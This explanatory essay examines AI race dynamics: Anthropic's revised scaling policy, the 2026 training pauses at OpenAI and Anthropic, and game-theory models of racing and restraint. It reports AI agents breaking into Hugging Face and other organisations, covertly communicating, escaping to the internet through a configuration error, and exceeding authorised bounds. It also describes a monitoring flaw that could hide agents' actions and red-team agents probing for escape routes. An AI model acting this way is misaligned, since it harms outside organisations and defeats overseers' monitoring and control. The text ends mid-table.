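The new policy still commits Anthropic to delaying a "highly capable" model in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

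With these promises, Anthropic acts like a player in a trust game, who will show restraint if the others do. The promises don't commit it to any delay when the race is close and at least one rival is careless, which is when the temptation to cut corners is strongest. Amodei has said that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that clear evidence of a safe lead will be rare.

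The commitments also depend on what counts as highly capable. Under the July 2026 revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. METR found that Anthropic was moving twice as fast as a year earlier, but that finding concerned well-specified tasks. Anthropic's test compares progress in overall capability with a stricter baseline, the fastest sustained progress the company has seen without significant help from AI.

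In place of the earlier promise, Anthropic committed to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and to seeking outside reviews. Since April it has also stated that it might pause in other circumstances, and in the July text it added that it "would strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision to the company's judgment at the time.

There is a reasonable case for the change. A promise that a company would abandon under pressure gives little protection, and a conditional promise rewards rivals for becoming more careful. But the old promise was an example for others to copy, and Anthropic dropped it before the situation the company feared had occurred. By Anthropic's own theory of a race to the top, dropping it should make it easier for other companies to refuse such promises.

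### The pauses of 2026

Both companies stopped some of their work within months, though neither had promised to stop regardless of what its rivals did. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then discovered that its models had been able to communicate for months through what was in effect a shared message board, according to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

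OpenAI first stopped using its frontier models for research tasks in which they could run code or reach the internet, and reviewed these tasks before resuming them. It then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, until 28 August according to its post *Path to Astra*. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

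OpenAI paused partly because of the break-in and partly because it had preliminary evidence that Astra, its next model, might reach "Critical", the highest level of danger from hacking in the Preparedness Framework. A written policy therefore helped to bring about the pause, even though the company had reserved the right to loosen it. Help Net Security reports that the pause involved substantial engineering work and significant costs and delays to research.

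Anthropic also slowed down that summer, after finding that its models had breached real organisations during badly configured tests. It halted external evaluations of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it disclosed on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that such pauses were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", and thought the companies still lacked serious preventative controls.

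On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company contained the incident but stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training. The company found no easy way for agents to have reached the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

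Two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had examined OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

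OpenAI also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Meta delayed the launch of its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Mark Zuckerberg cited the delay in September while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

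On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of its next pretraining run, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). No new incident prompted the delay, which will last at least six weeks, and longer if Amodei is not satisfied with progress on safety by then. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and moved technical staff to safety and security. According to UNN, the extra time has already helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

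Anthropic will now also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic may also be more willing to accept a long wait if its rivals have to accept it too, as its policy since February would suggest. Amodei has said the company may lengthen the wait over time.

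### Did rivals gain?

The case for dropping unconditional promises depends on the claim that a company that stops alone falls behind and achieves little. Anthropic made this claim in a report summarised by Fudan University. The pauses of 2026 are a first, weak test of it.

There is no clear sign so far that pausing has allowed a rival to overtake a company. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, while the gap between the leading American companies is typically up to a few months. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest run. Anthropic, its closest competitor, was also holding back some of its own work that summer, so it wasn't free to take full advantage of the pauses. The benefit to a rival might take months to appear, and it is too early to judge the effect of Anthropic's delay, which runs into January.

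The companies did lose time. Amodei called the setbacks in launching models "costly delays", and he considers a six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By that estimate, the delay uses up about a tenth to a quarter of the lead.

Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, ABC News reports, although the week before they had fallen below their initial offering price of $83. One day's trading in such a volatile share is weak evidence of the delay's effect, but it does count against the idea that shareholders will always punish a company for slowing down.

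## How does competition push developers to take more risk?

Even if shareholders forgive a company for slowing down, a rival may use the time to overtake it. A developer that fears this can give up some safety to stay in front, and researchers have built mathematical models to work out how much. Nobody has measured the quantities that go into these models, so their percentages are not forecasts. The models are more useful for identifying which features of a race make it dangerous.

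### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. This is the simplest form of the safety tax, in which each unit of safety lowers speed by one unit. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the winner's AI gets built.

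A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The term *e*, called *enmity*, is how much a team loses when a rival wins safely in its place. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins safely, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − *D*. The laggard would then win, with a payoff of almost *s* − *D*. If it let the leader win, it would get (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when

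*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader can set its safety level no higher than *D*/*e*, where *D* is its lead and *e* is the enmity, because above that level the laggard gains by reducing its own safety. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe.

In an example with a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, suppose the leader chose a safety level of 0.6. The laggard would get a payoff of 0.3 by letting the leader win and almost 0.5 by overtaking it. The leader would have to cut safety in response, the laggard would cut again, and so on. They stop when the leader is at 0.2 and the laggard at 0.1. At that point the laggard gets 0.1 by letting the leader win, and it would get less by overtaking because it would have to cut its safety below 0.1. The leader wins, with an 80 percent chance of disaster.

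This leaves the leader with a payoff of 0.2 and the laggard with 0.1. If both had taken every precaution, the more capable team would still have won, and the payoffs would have been five times as high, at 1 and 0.5. But neither team can reach that result alone. If only the leader returned to complete safety, the laggard would win with its safety level of 0.1, and the leader's payoff would drop to 0.05.

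### More teams, more enmity, more information

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race. When *μ* is small, a team can gain more by skipping precautions, and as *μ* approaches 0, every team drops all precautions.

The average gap between the best two of *n* teams is *μ*/(*n* + 1), so adding teams tends to shrink the leader's lead. If the teams know each other's capabilities and *μ* is no larger than *e*, the average chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)). When *μ* and *e* are both 0.5, the risk is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. Doubling the enmity, *e*, to 1 also raises the risk with two teams to 83 percent.

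The effect of information is less obvious. The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***μ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5** | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| ***μ* = 2, *e* = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In both rows, the danger is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when both teams are weak. That becomes rare as *μ* grows and skill matters more. When both capabilities are known, strong teams also take more risk if they are closely matched. Armstrong and colleagues warn that information increases the danger, but the first row includes an exception. When skill matters little and enmity is moderate, teams are safer knowing both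 capabilities than knowing only their own.

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they make it safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With *μ* at 6 and *e* at 0.5, the risk falls from about 2 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. In most other cases, Armstrong and colleagues think mergers between teams would help. They also recommend building trust and sharing technology to reduce enmity.

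*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study another way of reducing enmity. Under a windfall clause, developers promise to donate part of any enormous profit from AI to good causes. In the earlier example, suppose that the winner has to donate half its profit and that each team values donated money at 80 percent of money it keeps. Winning safely is then worth 0.9 to a team, and a rival's safe victory is worth 0.65. The effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28, so the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.36 rather than 0.2, and both teams are better off despite the donation.

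Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs it, so that nobody is bound alone. They acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts and keep the money. The idea would also be hard to apply to governments, because a state that wins military dominance can't easily share it.

### When luck matters

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, but research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the lower-scoring side a chance too. In its model, a state whose score is higher by *k* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)), where *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. If *m* is 0, each side has a 50 percent chance. A score advantage of 0.1 gives a 62 percent chance of winning when *m* is 5 and an 88 percent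 chance when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the higher-scoring side's chance of winning approaches 100 percent, as Armstrong and colleagues assume.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety raises the chance of winning more. Decisiveness also affects whether states should know about each other's progress. Finding out where they stand leads states to compete less if they are far apart, but to cut corners on safety if they are close. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness (*m*) was above about 6. At that level, a score advantage of 0.1 gives roughly a 65 percent chance of winning.

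AI companies face a similar question when they decide how much to reveal about unreleased systems. The leading American companies are so close together that disclosure might well alarm them. If the race ends when one company reaches AGI just ahead of the others, then judging by the model, they would be safer knowing less. If they are competing for a market in which the runner-up still has customers, enmity and decisiveness are both lower, and openness is more likely to help. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that exaggerated claims of rapid, certain progress can increase the danger by themselves, because they make cutting corners look more rewarding than it is.

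### Why safer technology may not make a race safer

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that more safety research can backfire. In their model, two states gradually learn how to use a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it has learned enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster. Waiting gives a state the chance to reach the highest level of knowledge, at which it can deploy the technology without risk, but its rival may deploy first.

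In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, the safest equilibrium is for both states to wait, and to use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. If the chance is below about 17 percent, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have. If researchers reduce the chance from 21 to 16 percent, each deployment is safer, but the states no longer hold back. Under the example's other settings, the chance that the race ends in disaster then rises from less than 10 percent to more than 16 percent.

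This effect is known as risk compensation. It could also occur if an AI company improved its monitoring and then ran agents that it would otherwise have kept switched off. But once both sides are using their most powerful technology anyway, any further safety improvement reduces the overall risk. Both sides are more likely to reach that point when enmity is high, so safety research helps most reliably in the most hostile races. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back a small safety advance until they have a larger one to share.

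*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed or pause at any time. In this model, faster safety research makes the firms more likely to slow down so that safety can catch up. But racing remains a possible equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI.

Stafford and colleagues also found that a large lead isn't always safer than a close race. A laggard with no real chance of winning tends to give up, but one with some chance and strong enmity toward the leader may gamble on technology it barely understands. The leader may then hurry to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard catches up, it can compete with technology it understands better, and the risk falls. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports experimental support for the danger from laggards.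 Measures that hold a rival back, such as chip export controls, could therefore reduce or increase the risk, depending on whether the rival still thinks it can win.

### How carelessness spreads

Developers may imitate successful competitors without calculating an equilibrium. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, studied this with evolutionary game theory, in which successful conduct spreads because others copy it. They simulated a population of 100 developers who race against each other in pairs.

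In the model, two developers race over a set number of rounds. In each round, a developer either pays for precautions and moves at speed 1, or skips them and moves at a higher speed, *v*. The two share some income in every round according to their speed, and the first to complete all the rounds also wins a large prize. A developer that always skips precautions has a probability *p* of suffering a disaster that wipes out all its gains, and one that skips them half the time runs half that risk. A developer caught skipping precautions earns nothing for that round.

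When the race is short, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. Suppose the prize is worth 1, and careless developers move 1.5 times as fast but have a 60 percent chance of disaster. Two careful developers split the prize and get 0.5 each. Two careless ones split it too, but they finish sooner and have only a 40 percent chance of keeping it, so each gets 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. A careless developer facing a careful one takes the whole prize, worth 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and the careful one gets nothing. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by being careless whatever the other does, even though both would get more if both were careful.

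More generally, two careful developers do better than two careless ones when 1/2 is greater than (1 − *p*)*v*/2, which means *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*. Carefulness spreads only if it does better than carelessness against an opponent who is equally likely to be careful or careless, which requires *p* to be above a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3*v*). For a speed of 1.5, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent.

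| Chance of disaster if careless | Better for the developers as a group | What spreads | Effect of enforcing precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Carelessness | Carelessness | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Precautions | Carelessness | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Precautions | Precautions | Little or none |

Han and colleagues also modeled developers who start out careful and then copy their opponent's previous move. Such retaliation often sustains cooperation in repeated games, but in a short race it doesn't change the thresholds, because the careless developer gains a small lead in the first round and the other never catches up. With more than two developers, the middle range grows, because a single careless competitor can beat all the careful ones.

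In a very long race, the prize is too distant to matter much, so developers care mainly about income in each round. Suppose each round's market is worth 4, precautions cost 1, careless developers are again 1.5 times as fast, and each careless developer has a 50 percent chance of being found out each round. If the risk of disaster is only 10 percent, two careless developers average 1.35 each per round, while two careful ones get 1 each. Precautions still tend to spread, because a careful developer facing a careless one averages 1.8, since it gets the whole market whenever its opponent is found out. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage more risk-taking in this situation, for example by monitoring developers less.

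This conclusion depends heavily on whose welfare counts. Han and colleagues measure it by the average payoff of the developers. Even in a version they tested where a disaster hurts everyone in the race, people outside the race don't count. If a disaster could also harm the public, precautions would be worth enforcing at lower levels of risk. The model also favours carelessness by assuming that finishing 1.5 times as fast makes the prize 1.5 times as valuable. A regulator who cared less about getting AGI early would set the thresholds lower.

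Inequality between developers can make carelessness less common. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) ran the same races on networks in which each developer competes with and copies its neighbours. When every developer had the same number of neighbours, the results hardly changed. When a few had far more connections than the rest, carelessness became less common in short races, though regulation would still help under some conditions. The well-connected developers tended to take precautions, and others copied them. In long races, making the single best-connected developer permanently careful was usually enough to make all the others careful, even when more risk-taking would have brought greater benefits.

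The result offers some support for Anthropic's hope that a careful leader can start a race to the top. But the developers in the model differ in how many connections they have, not in their ability to build AI. Well-connected developers also earn more because they take part in more races, and when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided earnings by the number of connections, the benefit almost disappeared. Their simulations had between 100 and about 1,000 developers, whereas only a handful of companies are at the frontier of AI.

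### Where the models may not fit

In most of these models, increasing safety always reduces speed or performance. Where customers pay for reliability, a developer can increase safety without falling behind, so the pressure to cut corners is weaker than the models predict.

Another assumption is that developers know how much risk they are taking. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that accepts an 80 percent chance of disaster does so knowingly, because the alternative is worse for it. Real developers disagree about the danger, and some may skip a precaution because they think it unnecessary. Competition may then favour the developer that underestimates the risk most, since it gives up the least speed for safety. That developer could cause a disaster that no well-informed competitor would have risked.

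Developers' capabilities also change during real races, as DeepSeek showed when it caught up with OpenAI's o1. A leader whose methods are easy to copy can't count on keeping the lead that lets it be careful. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the laggard can catch up, but only through its own research, and at a rate that doesn't depend on how far ahead the leader is.

AI development also doesn't have to stop when someone wins. Several companies may run dangerous systems at the same time, and any of those systems could cause a disaster. In a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the risk rises when the loser's precautions affect the outcome too. Each side then controls only part of the danger, so its own precautions protect it less and it has less reason to take them.

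The models also treat enmity as a fixed number, and Armstrong and colleagues leave out cases where it exceeds 1, meaning a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival win. In practice, people can change how much they fear a rival's victory. If the trailing team's leaders persuade themselves that coming second would be a catastrophe, enmity rises, and the team in front has to give up more safety to stay ahead, even if its lead hasn't changed.

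## Is racing the rational choice for a state?

Models of corner-cutting usually assume a race and predict how careful the competitors will be, but a government first has to decide whether to race at all. Advocates of racing often argue that it has no real choice, because it would lose by holding back if its rival races and win by racing if its rival holds back. Since 2025 several researchers have tested this argument with models of two states and reached conflicting answers, mostly because they make different assumptions about what a state achieves by holding back alone.

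### The prize against the shared danger

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the think tank RAND, give each of two countries a choice between restraint and racing. The countries choose once, at the same time. Exactly one of them will build AGI, and the model has four quantities:

- *A* is the value of coming first.
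- *B* is the value of coming second, which includes the benefits of adopting the other country's AGI later.
- *c* is a cost that both countries pay if either of them races. It covers loss of control, misuse to create weapons of mass destruction, and conflict between great powers.
- *x* is the slower country's chance of coming first when only the other one races. It lies between 0 and one half.

If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. Racing against a restrained rival therefore raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − *x*, and winning is worth *A* − *B* more than losing. Racing is the dominant strategy when

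(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is the gain from racing, and the right side is the danger racing creates. If the gain is smaller than the danger, the countries are in a trust game.

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *x* is 0.3. The gain from racing is then 0.2 × 6, or 1.2. The table shows one country's payoffs for two values of *c*.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restraint, *c* = 1** | 7 | 4.8 |
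| **Racing, *c* = 1** | 7.2 | 6 |
| **Restraint, *c* = 2** | 7 | 3.8 |
| **Racing, *c* = 2** | 6.2 | 5 |

When *c* is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race and get 6 instead of the 7 they would get if neither raced. When *c* is 2, it is a trust game, and a country does better by racing only if its rival races.

In this model, a country that is certain its rival will race should race too, however large *c* is. It will incur *c* either way, and holding back would only lower its chance of coming first. Otherwise, it should hold back if its confidence that the rival will do the same is greater than the gain from racing divided by *c*. This threshold falls as *c* grows, from 60 percent when *c* is 2 to 10 percent when *c* is 12.

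The gap between first and second place matters just as much. If know-how spreads so fast that *B* is 8 rather than 4, the gain from racing falls to 0.4, and even a *c* of 1 makes it a trust game. Abraham and colleagues expect incentives to keep favouring acceleration until countries share an understanding of the risks and have ways to coordinate. But they do not estimate the four quantities, so we can't tell from the model alone which game the United States and China are playing.

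### How likely does disaster have to be?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, analyzes the same question using the probability of losing control. In its model, if both states hold back, nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes, and both get a payoff of 0. If one state builds it alone, that state either wins or loses control of the superintelligence, which ruins both sides.

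If its rival holds back, a state does better by building AGI only if the chance of losing control of it is low enough. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the cut-off is 10 percent, because a 90 percent chance of gaining 1 offsets a 10 percent chance of losing 9. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below 10 percent and a trust game above it.

The post replied to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence could not work for AGI unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". By the same arithmetic, a 50 percent cut-off would be right only if doom were no worse than winning is good. The post adds that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk both put the risk at 10 percent or more, so on their own estimates an agreement to hold back could be stable.

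How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect the cut-off, but it does affect how much the two sides need to trust each other. Suppose that winning is worth 1, ruin is worth −9, and the chance of losing control is 20 percent. If losing the race is worth −1, a state should hold back once it is more than 44 percent sure that its rival will too. If losing is worth −4, it needs to be 67 percent sure.

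That does not rule out an objection from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the post also quotes. He expects any arms control agreement on superintelligence to be "extremely unstable", because either side could break out of it and gain a decisive advantage.

### What changes when the choice repeats

Countries can revise their AI policies every year, so each can threaten to retaliate if the other abandons mutual restraint. The threat fails if both know which round of decisions is the last. Neither can retaliate after that round, so both race in it. Because they will race in the last round regardless, neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

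The arrival of AGI would also end the game, but nobody knows when it would come. Abraham and colleagues therefore give AGI a fixed chance, *r*, of arriving in each round. In every round without AGI, both countries earn *interim returns* from ordinary AI, such as revenue from the systems they already have.

Interim returns can support restraint if careful development earns more than racing, perhaps because customers want reliable systems. In the example where *c* is 1 and the gain from racing is 1.2, suppose each country picks one pace and keeps to it. When *r* is 10 percent, restraint is stable if it earns just over 0.02 more per round than racing against a restrained rival. When *r* is 80 percent, the difference has to be more than 0.8, because the countries expect very few rounds before AGI arrives.

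Racing may also bring higher returns, since a faster developer often has the better product to sell. With *c* at 2 and *r* at 10 percent, mutual restraint breaks down if racing earns even 0.1 more per round. Commercial profits can therefore turn a trust game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

Abraham and colleagues also examine punishment. Both countries show restraint until one of them races, and from then on both race for good. If ordinary AI earns the same at either pace, the threat is enough to deter cheating when

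*c* > *r* × (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

A cheater gains an advantage only if AGI arrives in the round in which it cheats, because the rival races from then on. When *r* is 10 percent, restraint can last if *c* exceeds 0.12, compared with 1.2 in the one-shot game. Restraint can therefore last when *c* is 1, even though the one-shot game was a prisoner's dilemma at that value. If *r* rises to 90 percent, the threshold rises to 1.08 and restraint fails when *c* is 1.

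Both supports therefore weaken as a one-time prize gets closer. Fewer rounds of interim returns are left to lose, and a cheater is more likely to finish before anyone can respond. The length of a round also matters, because it represents the time a country needs to notice cheating and react. If a secret programme could run for two years, *r* is the chance of reaching AGI in those two years. This is why proposals for agreements depend heavily on verification.

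The model probably makes punishment look more effective than it would be, because in the model, racing changes who builds AGI but not when it arrives. If racing also brought AGI sooner, a cheater would have a better chance of winning before its rival could catch up.

### When a state should pause alone

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) describes conditions under which a state should hold back even if its rival races. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

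In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state either races, with a safety level of 0.85, or pauses, with a safety level of 1. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of disaster, and if a pausing state wins, there is none. They chose 15 percent after reviewing surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, taking precautions slows a state down, and only the winner's precautions matter.

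A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the *winner's advantage*. If *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing. A disaster does both sides equal harm, which is measured on the same scale and can be greater than 1. Luck also affects who wins, and the larger its effect, *σ* (sigma), the less certain the better-placed state is to win.

Each state has two thresholds, one for each thing its rival might do. Let *s* be the safety level of a racing state, *L* a state's chance of losing when both sides make the same choice, and *b* the speed advantage from racing, (1 − *s*)/*σ*. A state should pause in reply to a pause if the disaster cost is at least

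*W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−*b*)) × *L* − 1,

and it should pause in reply to racing if the cost is at least

*sW*/(1 − *s*) × (e^*b* − 1) × *L* − 1.

With *s* at 0.85, *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, *b* is 1.5. For two equally capable states, *L* is one half, and the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. These thresholds separate three of the "worlds" that Roussel and colleagues describe. In Preemption, the harm from a disaster is less than 1.6 times the value of a safe win, and both states race. In Trust, the harm is between 1.6 and 8.9 times that value, and each state pauses only if it expects the other to. In Safe Harmony, the harm is more than 8.9 times that value, and pausing is the dominant strategy.

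The remaining world, Subversion, appears when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader's advantage in capability is 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 a state gains by skipping safety. If both states made the same choice, the leader would win 88 percent of the time. The four thresholds then give the following results.

| Disaster cost | Leader | Laggard | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.35 | Races | Races | 15% |
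| 1.35 to 3.56 | Pauses | Races | 6% |
| Above 3.56 | Pauses | Pauses | 0% |

In the middle row, the leader can pause because it still wins 62 percent of the time, while the laggard races because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. When the harm from a disaster exceeds 3.56, the laggard pauses too. Neither side has to trust the other, because the laggard can work out that the leader will pause whatever the laggard does. Between equal states, the harm has to reach 8.9 before a pause is as secure.

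Pausing becomes attractive sooner if the prize is smaller or luck plays a larger role. For equal states, lowering the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 reduces the two thresholds to 0.8 and 5.9. Keeping the advantage at 1 but doubling *σ* to 0.2 reduces them to 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but one state always wins in their equations, so *σ* measures uncertainty about which state will win.

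In this model, a pause is a careful race in which one state still builds superintelligence, but without risk, and each state has the same odds of winning as if both had raced. A moratorium as most people understand it would halt development, which could postpone the benefits for decades or end in a scramble when the halt expired. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has objected that a moratorium would "delay innovation" and give China an enormous advantage. The model addresses the objection about China but includes no penalty for delay.

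Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, which would bring a stable moratorium closer. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration that 28 countries signed at that year's Bletchley Park summit, and the national safety institutes founded since. But a government gives up little by signing a declaration, so its signature is weak evidence of whether it thinks disaster would be as bad as winning would be good, or ten times as bad. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay on the same model from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more than they risk.

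### When the size of the disaster drops out

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes more bleakly that the prospect of a worse disaster does nothing to deter states already racing. He models a state that could deploy AGI and has to decide whether to go first.

Suppose that two states could each deploy an AGI system that has an 80 percent chance of being safe. The first to deploy loses 10 by deploying and gains 30 if the system is safe, but both states lose 100 if it is unsafe. The first state's expected payoff is −6, which is 24 from safe AGI minus 20 from disaster and 10 from deployment. The other state's is −20, because it faces the same risk of disaster and gains nothing. Each state therefore tries to deploy first, since −6 is better than −20, even though both would get 0 if neither deployed.

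The expected loss of 20 appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following, leaving only the prize and the cost of deployment. In this example, leading beats following whenever AGI is worth more than 12.5, however large the loss from a disaster. But deployment is worth the risk for the leader only when AGI is worth more than 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If a disaster causes a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the upper limit rises to 262.5 and the lower one stays at 12.5. States have the same incentive to lead, but deployment is a mistake in many more cases.

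Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state normally avoids nuclear war by not launching a first strike, so the more destructive the war would be, the stronger its reason to hold back. But a state is still exposed to its rival's AGI even if it doesn't deploy its own.

That conclusion assumes that if one state holds back, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system just as soon. Tan defends the assumption by noting that Abraham and colleagues model a choice made before the race begins, while he models its final stage. But in his own equations, AI becomes safer the longer developers work on safety. Suppose one state's restraint reassured its rival enough to wait until the system was 95 percent safe. The expected loss from disaster would fall to 5, and the size of the disaster would matter again, because the follower's −5 would be better than the leader's −6.

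Tan's remedies change the payoffs directly. In one, a regulator would require the leader to pay a deposit, which it would lose if it deployed AGI without a safety certificate. To protect both countries' interests fully, the deposit would have to be twice the harm a disaster would do to each of them. In the example, that is 200, far more than the value of AGI. Tan accepts that nobody could deposit enough to cover human extinction, but thinks smaller deposits would still help. It is unclear who could collect a deposit from a nuclear power.

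The other remedy is to share AGI's value. In the example, the leader would wait as long as is best for the two countries together only if the follower received at least 40 percent. With an equal split, neither state would gain anything by going first.

### Sabotage

A state can also interfere with its rival's progress. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other.

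For example, suppose each country's growth is worth 6 if nobody interferes, and sabotage takes 4 from the victim and gives the saboteur 1 by improving its relative position. A country then gets 7 instead of 6 by sabotaging a peaceful rival, and 3 instead of 2 by sabotaging a rival that is also sabotaging it. Both countries therefore choose sabotage, and each ends up with 3 instead of 6.

Root then adds complications one at a time: "wonder weapons" (powerful arms that might follow from a breakthrough in AGI), then repeated play and preemptive strikes. Each makes the competition more intense and less stable, even repeated play, which is the standard route to cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. The two countries might cooperate to stop AGI from spreading under some conditions, but only when Root includes risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment or the spread of dangerous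 systems.

Shared danger has opposite effects in Root's and Tan's models. Whether a government would carry out sabotage is a separate question. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

### Does one state's restraint reduce the danger?

The dispute over which game-theory model fits the race is largely about how much danger a state adds by racing when its rival is already racing.

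| Model | Danger added by racing if the rival restrains | Danger added if the rival races | Best reply to a racing rival |
|---|---|---|---|
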